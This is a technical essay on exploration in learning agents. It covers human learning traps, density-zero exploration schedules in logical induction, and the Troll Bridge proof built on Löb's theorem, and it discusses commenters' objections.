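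People who chose the other option only occasionally therefore got few rewards from it. The adversary achieved this by predicting their choices, without needing to know their motives. But the rules required exactly 25 rewards for each option, so someone who chose the other option in every round would have collected all 25, the same number as someone who always chose the target. At the bridge, too, a traveller has to commit to crossing to find out that it is worthwhile, although in that case the neglected option is much better than the alternative.

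People may also stop exploring if exploring is rarely rewarded. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, studied why people who have experienced outcomes beyond their control may fail to notice when they regain control. They found that how much people explored depended more on how often exploring was rewarded than on its average reward or on how much control people felt they had. A troll that spoils every exploratory choice makes these rewards as rare as possible. In these experiments, though, payoffs did not depend on why a person chose an option.

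The hardest part for a real troll would be telling exploratory choices from deliberate ones. Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, found that people explore in two ways. When they expect to make several more choices rather than one, they favour the option they know less about, and they choose more randomly. A troll could partly predict the first tendency from a person's record, much as it can predict UCB1's crossings. It could recognise a random choice only afterwards, by noticing that the person took an option they seemed to rate lower. But the study identified both tendencies by comparing many choices under different conditions, which does not show whether any single choice was exploratory, since the person might just have changed their mind.

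Response times could also help a troll guess when someone is trying something out. In the competition, participants facing the pattern-based algorithm took longer to choose the other option than to choose the target, but the algorithm did not use this information.

Such a troll would not have to be right every time. Suppose a traveller starts with a low opinion of crossing, then judges it only by the share of their own crossings that succeed, and crosses only to explore until that share exceeds half. If the troll recognises 75% of exploratory crossings, the other 25% succeed. The chance that successes ever outnumber failures is then 0.25/0.75, or one third, so at least two thirds of such travellers would never learn to cross. At 90% accuracy, at least eight in nine would never learn. These figures assume that the travellers explore indefinitely. If they give up after a few failures, as many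 people seem to do, even more would never learn to cross.

### What protects people

The agents in the bridge examples learn only from their own crossings, but people can also watch and listen to others. Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, tested whether this helps in the bee game. In two experiments with 324 people in total, participants first learned alone, then watched a simulated player's choices without seeing the results. Budiono and colleagues ran similar experiments and, in some of them, also told participants which rule their partner used. The table shows how many people who had settled on a one-feature rule later found the correct rule.

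| What these people learned from others | Hayes and colleagues | Budiono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they continued alone | not tested | 0% |
| Choices of a partner with a different wrong rule | about 30% | under 10% |
| Choices of a partner with the correct rule | nearly 40% | about 33% |
| Choices and stated rule of a partner with a different wrong rule | not tested | over 30% |
| Choices and stated rule of a partner with the correct rule | not tested | 80% |

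The groups were small, with 19 to 32 people in each group in Budiono and colleagues' experiments. Participants' partners in these experiments were computer programs, and an earlier experiment with real pairs was inconclusive because only seven people with a one-feature rule were paired with someone who had the correct one. Still, stating the correct rule clearly helped people far more than showing them a set of choices from which they had to work it out. People were also fairly selective about what they copied. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, nearly everyone who already had the correct rule kept it after watching someone use a worse one.

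Information from others would help less at the bridge if it only made people curious. Hayes and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to renewed exploration. People who had been stuck approached 64% of the bees after watching a partner with the correct rule, compared with 50% after watching someone use the same wrong rule they were using. The additional bees they approached were often harmless, which showed them that their rule was wrong. But a traveller who sees others cross and decides to test the bridge would be blown up, and might conclude that the others had just been lucky. This traveller needs to trust the others enough to believe that crossing is the better choice before trying it.

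Greater curiosity would help against a learning trap but not against the troll. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned the task's true structure better (*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*).

General knowledge of how the world works can give people the confidence they need without a trial. A traveller who knows that engineers have inspected the bridge, and that heavy lorries use it every day, has good reason to cross deliberately the first time. But general assumptions can also mislead. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment knew that combinations of features determined which bees were dangerous, yet many still settled on a single feature. One explanation Liu and colleagues consider is a general preference for simple rules. The traveller's ordinary beliefs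 about bridges also become a handicap once the bridge has collapsed a few times. Bridges do not normally respond to what people are thinking, so the traveller would sensibly conclude that this one is unsafe.

People are better prepared when they are dealing with other people, because they expect other people to care about motives. For example, an employer may turn down applicants who seem to be applying only to see what the job market is like. An applicant who is rejected several times might guess the reason, and could then either decide whether they really want such a job or learn to sound more committed. A simple learner that records only actions and payoffs cannot form this hypothesis.

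People often have several reasons for doing the same thing, which also helps. Someone who has to cross the river to get to work will use the bridge whether or not they are curious about it, and will find that it holds. Everyday needs like this produce evidence about an option without any exploration, if they are strong enough to overcome a low opinion of it. They also make it harder for outsiders to work out why a person acted.

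But keeping one's reasons private offers only limited protection, since Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used only past choices and rewards. Their adversaries were less effective against learners they had not been trained on. The adversary trained on human data got a simple value-based learner to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained on that learner got the simulated humans to choose it 58% of the time. People whose habits differ from those in the training data should therefore be harder to steer.

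Better models may reduce this advantage. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) draws on about 618,000 choices by 862 people among four options whose rewards changed over time. Neural networks and hybrids of neural networks and psychological models accounted for variation in these choices that basic learning models did not. The study did not try to influence anyone, but an adversary like Dezfouli and colleagues' depends on this kind of prediction.

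## Exploration schedules and the decisions they fail to cover

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people partly by timing, withholding rewards when people were likely to try the other option. A misleading trader in an agent's own market can also exploit timing. Exploring at a constant rate eventually bankrupts the rich trader in the 5-and-10 problem, but it permanently lowers the agent's payoff, so designers let exploration fade. The trader can then survive by mispricing the good action only on rounds when the agent hardly ever explores.

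### Letting exploration fade

An agent that explores on 10% of rounds will still do so after a billion rounds, long after it has learned which action is better. *density zero exploration*, a write-up of an idea of Garrabrant's, sets two requirements for a better schedule. The total amount of exploration must be infinite, so that a trader who always bets against a good action loses more than it can afford. The probability of exploring must also fall to zero, so that the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible. (This assumes that actions have only short-term effects. If an action would destroy all future value, the agent must never take it, and the two requirements conflict.)

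Suppose the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on round n, and exploring always means taking the good action it otherwise neglects. The probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so the agent explores once on average over all rounds, and there is a 29% chance that it never explores. A trader who can afford a few losses can keep the price of that action near zero forever.

With probability 1/n, the agent explores about 14 times in the first million rounds and 21 times in the first billion, and the total grows without limit. This bankrupts a trader who bets against the good action on every round. But the trader could bet only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The expected number of explorations on those rounds is

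1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2,

and one of the two is the certain exploration on round 1. After round 1,024, the chance that the agent ever explores on a power of 2 again is below 0.1%. It explores about seven more times by round one million, almost certainly on other rounds, and learns to take the good action there. On the powers of 2, the trader can keep the agent away from it.

If every round matters equally, this does little harm, since only 20 of the first million rounds are powers of 2. The harm is serious if those rounds carry most of the value. An agent that makes routine purchases every day and a major investment very rarely could get the investments wrong forever, even if it gets the purchases right.

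Making exploration fade more slowly does not help if the trader can compute the schedule. The trader waits for a round on which the probability of exploring is below ½, then for a later one on which it is below ¼, then ⅛, and so on, and bets only on those rounds. On average, the agent explores at most once across all those rounds.

Agents that explore without a coin toss can do even worse. Under Garrabrant's rule, the agent takes the 10 when the market's price for "the agent takes 10" is below a threshold. If the threshold in round n is 1/n, a second trader can stop the agent from exploring on every power of 2 after round 1 by holding the price just above the threshold. The shares this trader buys end up worthless, but they cost only about ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so buying one each time costs about a dollar in total. With a constant threshold of 0.1, each share would cost at least ten cents, and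 the trader would eventually run out of money.

### Covering every set of rounds

Garrabrant's repair, density-zero exploration, gives each set of rounds its own exploration schedule. The designer assigns a positive weight p(X) to every infinite set X that a program can pick out in polynomial time, with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth round in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. The total probability of exploring on round n is

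the sum over all X of p(X) · Xₙ,

where Xₙ is 1/k if n is the kth member of X, and 0 if n is not in X.

A simplified version with only three sets shows the effect:

| Set | Weight | Contribution on round 1,023 | Contribution on round 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | ½ | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Even rounds | ¼ | none | 0.05% |
| Powers of 2 | ¼ | none | 2.27% |
| Probability of exploring | | 0.05% | 2.37% |

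Round 1,024 is the eleventh power of 2, so the agent is nearly fifty times as likely to explore on it as on the round before. For any set X with weight p(X), the expected number of explorations on rounds in X is at least p(X) · (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which is infinite. The overall probability of exploring on a given round still falls to zero, because each set's contribution shrinks toward zero and the weights add up to 1. The scheme can ignore sets that no polynomial-time program can pick out, since no trader in the market could pick them out either.

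It follows that no trader can compute this schedule in polynomial time. Otherwise, a trader could wait for rounds with exploration probabilities below ½, ¼ and ⅛ as before, and the agent would not explore enough on that set of rounds. An agent using the scheme therefore needs more computing time than the traders have.

The guarantee also takes an extremely long time to have any effect. In the simplified version, the weight on powers of 2 does not add an average of two explorations until about round 2¹⁶⁷³, a number with more than 500 digits. A full version would have to give most sets far smaller weights. The scheme proves that the two requirements are compatible, but it is too slow to be practical.

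Reinforcement learning has a similar condition for problems in which the agent moves between situations, called states. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes policies that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". These policies take every action infinitely often in every state that the agent visits infinitely often, and eventually they almost always take the top-rated action. With such a policy and suitable learning rates, the standard algorithm SARSA learns the value of the best policy. If an agent visited some state only on rounds whose numbers are powers of 2, exploring with probability 1/n on round n would violate the condition, while exploring with probability 1/k on the kth visit would satisfy it. A reinforcement learner of this kind has a fixed list of states to cover, whereas traders can group rounds in infinitely many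 overlapping ways.

Oesterheld and colleagues use similar arithmetic to decide how often their agent tests each hypothesis. The hypotheses bid for control of each round. The winner pays its bid and receives the payoff, and no hypothesis can bid more than it owns. In round n, hypothesis number i also receives an allowance such as 1/(n · i²). Each hypothesis therefore receives unlimited money over time, even though the total allowance per round approaches zero.

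In this design, unlike density-zero exploration, hypotheses can save up for tests on rare decisions. If the i-th hypothesis bids only on rounds that are powers of 2, it collects about 0.69/i² from one such round to the next, so it can keep buying tests there at a steady rate. A bad hypothesis can do this too. If its best rival always bids 0.5, the tenth hypothesis can buy a useless test on about one in every 72 powers of 2, forever. The agent's average loss on those powers of 2 then never goes to zero, even though its average loss over all rounds does. Under density-zero exploration, the chance of a useless trial falls toward zero on every set of rounds.

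None of these schedules solves the problem at the troll's bridge, because they all rely on exploration to eventually settle the misleading trader's bets and show that they were wrong. If the troll destroys the bridge during every exploratory crossing, a trader who bets that crossing yields 0 will win every time. Fading exploration only reduces the number of wasted crossings.

### When results arrive late

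If an agent explores by independent random draws, probability theory guarantees that it will explore infinitely often on every set in Garrabrant's scheme. If it explores when a market price is low instead, proving this takes a different argument, which relies on no trader being able to exploit the market. *a difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) describes the obvious version of that argument and a gap in it.

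Suppose the agent stopped exploring on some set of rounds, while the market still gave exploration a probability of about 1/k on the kth of them. A trader could sell a share of "the agent explores" on each of these rounds and would never have to pay out after the last exploration. Its income would be 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … dollars, which grows without limit. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the agent must keep exploring.

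The gap appears when news of whether the agent explored reaches the market late. Until it arrives, the trader might still owe a dollar on each share it has sold. If the delays keep growing, so does the number of unsettled shares. The trader's possible debt then has no limit, so the trader does not count as exploiting the market.

A cautious trader could wait for each result before selling again, but then it would sell too rarely to earn much. Suppose the price on round n is 1/n dollars and the result of that round arrives on round 2ⁿ. The trader sells for 50 cents on round 2, 25 cents on round 4, 6 cents on round 16 and almost nothing on round 65,536. However long it continues, it earns only about 81 cents in total. Most proofs about logical inductors avoid this problem because they concern errors that recur without shrinking, so a trader can wait as long as it needs to between bets and still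 make unlimited profits.

The author later added a solution to the post. It works if the set contains a series of rounds that a program can identify quickly, and if the result of each round in the series arrives by about the time of the next. In the example, rounds 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on form such a series. Garrabrant's scheme gives this series its own weight w, so the agent explores with probability at least w/k on the kth round of the series. A trader selling one share at a time would now receive at least w, w/2, w/3 and so on, which again adds up to an unlimited amount. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often on the series, and hence on the larger set. The author considers the original objection correct but no longer very relevant.

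### Who can predict exploration

A schedule can explore often enough and still fail if traders know exactly when it will explore. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) discusses a player who repeatedly chooses one of two biased coins to toss and wins a dollar for each head. The player fixes in advance an endless list of tosses for each coin, such as tosses 1, 4, 9, 16, ... for one and 2, 5, 10, 17, ... for the other. On all remaining tosses, the player uses the coin with the better average so far. The scheduled tosses make up only 1,999 of the first million, and the player's average winnings approach those from always using the better coin.

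This works because a coin has the same bias on every toss, so the forced tosses give evidence about the rest. But a market can price an action differently on each round. If the 5-and-10 agent took the 10 only on a published list of rounds, the rich trader could price it correctly on those rounds and at zero on all others. The trader would lose no money, because its correct bets would cost it nothing and its wrong bets would be void when the agent didn't take the 10.

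Garrabrant's threshold rule avoids this problem because the market cannot predict when the rule will make the agent explore. A simpler program illustrates why. It goes left if the market price of "the program goes left" is below 50 cents, and right otherwise. If the price stayed at 60 cents, the program would always go right, and a trader could earn 60 cents a share by selling. If it stayed at 40 cents, the program would always go left, and a trader could earn 60 cents a share by buying. The price therefore converges to 50 cents.

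A restriction on traders prevents the market from predicting the program's choice. *Logical Induction* requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a very small price change can change them only slightly, but the program's choice switches abruptly at 50 cents. If traders could switch just as abruptly, they would all buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, and no price would balance their orders. The restriction guarantees a price that balances their orders, but it also prevents any trader from reliably profiting from knowing which side of 50 cents that price is on.

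This is weaker than the randomness of a coin toss, since the program may go left many times in a row. Its share of left turns only has to keep returning to about one half on any set of rounds that an efficient trader can pick out.

The choice is also fully determined in advance, so anyone with enough computing power to run the agent's market up to the relevant round can read the price and know what the agent will do. Running a market for longer makes it a stronger predictor. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) withstand traders with exponential rather than polynomial computing time. For n = 5, that is day 4,294,967,296. *Predictable Exploration* notes that if an agent bases its exploration on a market that has run for only a short time, agents that run theirs for longer can predict that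 exploration.

Computers more commonly use a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed. An adversary who knows the method and the seed can predict every draw. A powerful adversary might be able to work out the seed without being told it. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion possible sequences. If the agent explores on 10% of rounds, a record of about 70 rounds, showing which were exploratory, contains roughly enough information to identify the right sequence.

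Hardware random number generators, which draw on physical noise, remove this weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that to predict an agent that uses one, an adversary would need the generator's exact output as well as the agent's source code. They think that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently of their surroundings in practice. But they object to making this ability a requirement of rationality, because an agent without it is conceivable, and a theory of learning should not depend on such agents being rare.

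| What determines when the agent explores | Can its own market predict it? | Can a much more powerful predictor? | Can an observer tell after the draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market price below a threshold | No | Yes | Yes, from the price |
| Pseudorandom generator | Not without the seed | Yes, if it can find the seed | Yes, from the draw |
| Hardware random generator | No | No | Yes, from the draw |

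Whether unpredictable exploration helps the agent depends on when the other party has to commit. A trader must place its bets before the agent acts, so it cannot avoid the rounds in which exploration will expose it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem must also fill the box in advance, but there unpredictability can hurt the agent. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a case in which exploration fails because the predictor cannot tell when the agent explores.

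The troll can wait until the agent is on the bridge before deciding whether to blow up the bridge. In *Musings on Exploration*, it does so whenever an agent with a randomised exploration rule randomises, so it needs to detect the random draw but not predict it. A hardware random number generator can keep the draw secret until the agent steps onto the bridge, but the troll can still act before the agent reaches the other side.

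## The Troll Bridge proof: refusing an action by reasoning alone

The agents in the earlier examples learned to avoid the bridge because their exploratory crossings failed. An agent that can reason about its own program may refuse to cross without ever seeing a failure, because it can prove that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. Sam Eisenstat discovered the argument, and Abram Demski set it out in *Troll Bridge*. It rests on Löb's theorem, as does the self-fulfilling proof in the 5-and-10 problem.

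### Löb's theorem

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers, PA can also express statements about what a program will do and about what PA itself can prove. Write □S for "PA proves S". Löb's theorem is:

if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

Bailitis (2024) explains that, by Löb's theorem, anyone trying to prove S in PA can assume that S has a proof.

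By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □S → S only for statements S that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □S → S means only that S is true if PA proves it, which anyone who trusts PA believes for every S. For example, let S be "0 = 1". Then □S → S amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and so is consistent. If PA could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

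Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, trace Löb's theorem to a question Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had shown that PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves every such sentence.

The standard proof uses a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → S. Roughly, L means "if this sentence has a proof, then S". Assume that PA proves □S → S.

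1. If L has a proof, PA proves □L → S. It also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L. So it proves S.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □L → □S.
3. Combining this with the assumption, PA proves □L → S.
4. That is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. L now has a proof, so PA proves □L and, by step 3, S.

### The agent that searches for proofs

In Demski's version of the bridge, the agent's utility is:

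- 0 if it stays;
- +10 if it crosses and PA is consistent;
- −10 if it crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves a contradiction.

The troll is supposed to punish anyone who crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

The agent goes through the possible utilities from highest to lowest and takes the first action it can prove would yield that utility. If it finds no proof, it stays. This design resists the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem. If PA proved that the agent would not cross, it would also prove that crossing yields +10, since a false condition implies everything, and the agent would then cross. *Musings on Exploration* calls this an implicit exploration step because it has the same effect as a chicken rule without a separate clause in the program.

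Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The following argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields +10 or 0. It would not cross because of a proof of −10, since it can prove that staying yields 0.
4. PA therefore proves both that crossing yields −10 and that it yields something else. Utility has only one value, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
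5. It follows that PA also proves that crossing yields +10. The agent's program makes it cross when such a proof exists, and PA can verify this. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
6. PA now proves that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, its utility is −10. This is B.
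8. Steps 1 to 7 show that □B → B.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent reasons in PA, so it finds this proof. It can also prove that staying yields 0. As long as PA is consistent, the agent cannot prove that crossing yields anything better, so it stays.

Step 6 derives only an explosion, which follows because the troll has made the explosion depend on whether PA is consistent. The step does not claim that PA is inconsistent, and it does not derive a contradiction from the fact that PA proves one, which PA cannot do in general. At an ordinary bridge, the argument would fail at this step.

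The published proof goes directly from the conflicting utilities to PA's inconsistency, and commenters on the post supplied the reasoning in steps 4 and 5. One of them, Stuart, found a more serious gap. Demski supposes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition, which is invalid in general. If it were allowed, PA could prove (□S → S) → S for every S, and taking S to be "0 = 1" would give a proof in PA that PA is inconsistent. The list above fixes this by reversing the two suppositions, so that Löb's theorem is applied only after both have been dropped. Demski uses this order in the later versions of the proof.

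Stuart also pointed out that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no proof. If it crosses by default, crossing no longer implies that it had a proof, and step 3 fails. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail. If the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default, the proof works again.

### A short proof of a bad conclusion

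Eisenstat gives an earlier version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. His agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. Crossing yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and staying yields 5.

His proof supposes that the agent crosses and does not get 0. Then PA is consistent, and the agent has found a proof that crossing yields 10. PA proves that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent crosses and gets 10. Since PA is consistent and proves the supposition, adding the supposition to PA as an axiom cannot create a contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So the supposition contradicts PA, and PA proves that if the agent crosses, it gets 0.

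Garrabrant had informally conjectured that short proofs show what would happen if an agent took an action. Eisenstat's example is evidence against this. Suppose the agent considers only proofs up to length n. The proof that crossing yields 0 is short, and its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA can also prove that crossing yields 10, by running the agent's program to the end and confirming that it does not cross, but any such proof is too long for the agent to find, however large n is.

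### An agent that weighs risks

Demski accepts the proof-searching agent's refusal to cross, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent and the agent cannot prove that. He objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would cause an explosion, when it should be unsure what would happen. An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, since it can accept a small risk for a large gain.

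The agent in his second version assigns probability 1 to everything its logic proves and 0 to everything its logic refutes. It decides as follows:

- if its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses;
- if its probability of staying is 0, it stays;
- otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal.

The first two clauses are a chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge if the first clause makes the agent cross. That clause never applies if the agent's logic is consistent, but the agent cannot prove this.

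The proof is shorter than before. Suppose the agent's logic proves B and the agent crosses. Its conditional expectation for crossing is −10, or undefined if its probability of crossing is 0. Staying is worth 0, so crossing can't have looked better than staying. The agent must therefore have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0, so the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that □B → B, and Löb's theorem gives B. The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

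The size of the possible loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion costs only 0.000001, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is inconsistent. If it weighed the risk in the ordinary way, it would value crossing at

0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 0.000001 ≈ 9.9.

An agent that weighed the probability that its logic was faulty would cross unless that probability was above 99.99999%. The agent in the proof instead values crossing at −0.000001, which is less than the 0 it gets for not crossing, so it refuses.

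The agent's doubts about its own logic cancel out of the calculation. Let q be the probability it gives to its logic being inconsistent. Once it has the proof, it believes that it will cross only if its logic is inconsistent, so it gives probability q to crossing and also q to crossing and being blown up. The probability of an explosion given that it crosses is therefore q/q = 1, whether q is 1% or one in a trillion. Demski and Garrabrant's agent with the cosmic ray had the same problem, since it would take the right-hand path only if its circuits were damaged. But that agent already had a habit of going left, whereas the agent at the bridge deduces that it will refuse to cross.

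Breaking ties by crossing would not protect the agent, because the troll could also blow up the bridge after a tie. A more promising objection is that real agents have not worked out every consequence of their beliefs. One commenter noted that a proof of B might exist without the agent having found it, so the agent could still cross because crossing looked better. If □ instead means "the agent can find a proof", the agent's search is limited, and the usual form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski accepted this second reading of □, but replied that an agent with a limited search can still prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself under some extra assumptions. He referred to work by Andrew Critch for the details and acknowledged that such an agent is not guaranteed to find the right proof.

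An agent that reasons with probabilities is still vulnerable to the Troll Bridge proof if it believes what it has proved. Demski reports in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so one cannot, in general, replace "PA proves S" with "the agent thinks S is likely" and keep the theorem. But the proof uses the theorem only for provability. Probabilities enter at the end, when the agent treats the result as certain.

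### Adding random exploration

Demski objects to the natural fix of making the agent cross at random now and then so that it can see that the bridge holds. An agent that crosses at random is also crossing for some reason other than crossing being a good idea, so the troll should punish exploratory crossings too.

In this third version, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In a small share of rounds, it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the same rules as the probabilistic agent, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent was exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

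Suppose PA proves B for a certain round, and the agent crosses in that round. The agent could prove that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0, so it must have crossed for some reason other than expected gain. Either it was exploring, or it crossed even though its probability of crossing was 0, which requires an inconsistency. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases. Once again □B → B, and Löb's theorem gives B.

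From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, and each of these crossings fails, as B predicts. B is even true of this agent, since the agent crosses only for reasons that the troll punishes. More exploration would only give the agent more evidence for B.

Demski makes a stronger claim about an exploring agent that takes its expectations from a logical inductor. Such an agent may cross for a long time and reliably earn +10, as though it had learned that the bridge is safe, but eventually it finds the proof and stops crossing. *Troll Bridge* omits the derivation, which Demski describes as a little more complicated.

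Demski's earlier *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (posted as abramdemski, 2017) sketches a proof for a related agent. In round n, this agent uses an early stage of its market to choose a policy, a program that turns the market's later prices into an action. An exploratory crossing yields 0, any other crossing yields 10, and staying yields 5. Suppose that the early market contains a proof that crossing in round n yields 0, and that the agent crosses. If n is large enough, the market has learned to price actions in line with such proofs, so the best-rated policy would have been to stay. The agent must therefore have crossed as exploration, which yields 0. Löb's theorem then gives a proof that crossing yields 0 in every sufficiently late round.

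The agent can accept the proof after many safe crossings because the proof covers only late rounds. Each round has its own version of B, so the early rounds, in which the agent crossed deliberately and the bridge held, do not contradict the proof. An agent that consults an earlier stage of its market would take longer to find the proof, but would still find it eventually as long as that stage keeps getting later from round to round.

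Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano, another researcher, doubted it. Christiano thought that the phrase "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem both needed great care, and he suggested working through a case in which one trader starts with 90% of the market's wealth and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if the market gives a statement probability 1 as soon as it is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would wipe out this trader at once. He was less sure about markets whose probabilities move towards 1 quickly but not immediately, and he agreed that someone should check. The claim that a logical-inductor agent gives up a bridge it has crossed safely many times is therefore less secure than the other results.

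| Agent | The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and... | Utility: safe crossing / explosion / staying | Published argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's proof searcher | PA is inconsistent | 10 / 0 / 5 | Proof |
| Demski's proof searcher | PA is inconsistent | 10 / −10 / 0 | Proof, with gaps that can be filled |
| Probabilities with a chicken rule | its probability of crossing was 0 | 10 / −10 / 0 | Proof |
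| The same, with random exploration | it was exploring, or PA is inconsistent | 10 / −10 / 0 | Proof |
| Logical inductor that chooses policies | it was exploring | 10 / 0 / 5 | Unchecked sketch |

### Two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge

A simple learner whose exploratory crossings fail may also stop crossing for good, but only if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is low or weakly held. Optimistic initial beliefs cannot help the agents in the proofs, because Löb's theorem does not depend on those beliefs. Once an agent has the proof, it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion.

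In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski draws two tests from this contrast. The first is whether the example makes crossing impossible whatever the agent initially believes, since nobody would find it strange if the probabilistic agent stayed only when it thought its logic was probably inconsistent. The second is whether the agent still seems to have a way out that it isn't taking.

The simple learner's bridge fails the test of impossibility. Demski's harsher troll, which demands a record of successful crossings, passes that test but fails a second one, because it leaves the learner no way out. Demski thinks only the version for agents that reason logically passes both tests, because there it seems that the agent could simply cross safely.

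Asking whether any program would do well in the same environment is a more concrete test than asking whether an agent "seems" to have a way out, which is a matter of intuition. At the bridge that blows up only if PA is inconsistent, a program that always crosses earns +10, whereas no program can do so under the harsher troll. This shows that the reward is available at the first bridge and that the agent's way of reasoning keeps it from getting that reward. It does not settle what a reasoning agent should do, since the program would also cross a bridge that really was dangerous.

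### The comparison with Smoking Lesion

Demski compares the agent's reasoning with the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking does not cause cancer. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by their conditional expectations, seems to recommend against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Most people think this is a mistake, since giving up the pleasure of smoking would not remove the lesion.

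At the bridge, the inconsistency corresponds to the lesion. It would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge. The agent stays because crossing would be a sign of the inconsistency, although staying doesn't make its logic any sounder. The parallel is exact if everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody without it does either. The probability of cancer given smoking is then 1 however rare the lesion is, just as the size of the agent's small doubts about its logic cancelled out.

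Demski calls the proof-searching agent evidential, even though it has no probabilities, because it evaluates an action the way a probabilistic evidential agent does. Both add the action to what they know and see what follows, as if they had observed themselves taking it. Eisenstat identifies the same fault in his version. The proof goes from the agent's crossing back to the success of its search, although the search causes the crossing. He calls this "causally backwards". The step is logically valid, but it does not describe what would happen if the agent crossed. When statisticians use a causal diagram to work out the effect of an intervention, they cut the links that lead into the variable they are changing. Eisenstat concludes that there is not yet a good equivalent for logical facts.

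Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", partly because he is dissatisfied with how the original problem is set up. A common defence of evidential reasoning in the original is that people can notice their own urge to smoke, and smoking then gives them no further evidence about the lesion. The agent at the bridge has no comparable symptom. If its logic is consistent, the agent cannot prove this, so crossing still appears to give it new information.

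### Is the agent making a mistake?

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in ordinary words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That means I have proved that my logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. So the bridge will blow up, and I should not cross.

Demski accepted this as a fair description but doubted the reasoning was sound, and he offered an example from chess. A player can win in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player thinks that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, and that the attack would therefore fail. The player should instead work out where the move leads before deciding what it implies about their skill.

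After further discussion, Demski conceded part of the point. A player who has made several bad moves today may reasonably expect to make more, and can plan for this. But it makes no sense to reject a move only because one would play badly after it, when the only reason for expecting to play badly is having made that move. He could imagine deciding that the proof-searching agent's refusal to cross was reasonable, because that agent never takes risks and cannot know that crossing is safe. He saw no such excuse for the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish.

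Another commenter defended the idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. The commenter argued that if PA proves that a ball will keep rolling and the ball stops, PA is inconsistent. Likewise, if PA proves that the agent will stay and the agent crosses, the agent has made PA inconsistent. Someone who is not sure that PA is consistent cannot rule this out. Demski answered that an agent using PA can prove that no statement is both true and false, so it can be certain that the ball will not both stop and roll on, even though it cannot prove that PA is consistent. He objected that the agent's certainty seems to rest only on itself and that thinking in this way leads to poor results, but he did not think it absurd in principle for an agent to control PA's consistency. In a later comment, he wrote that his verdict on the proof-searching agent depends almost entirely on whether it is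 unreasonable for the agent to think it has this control.

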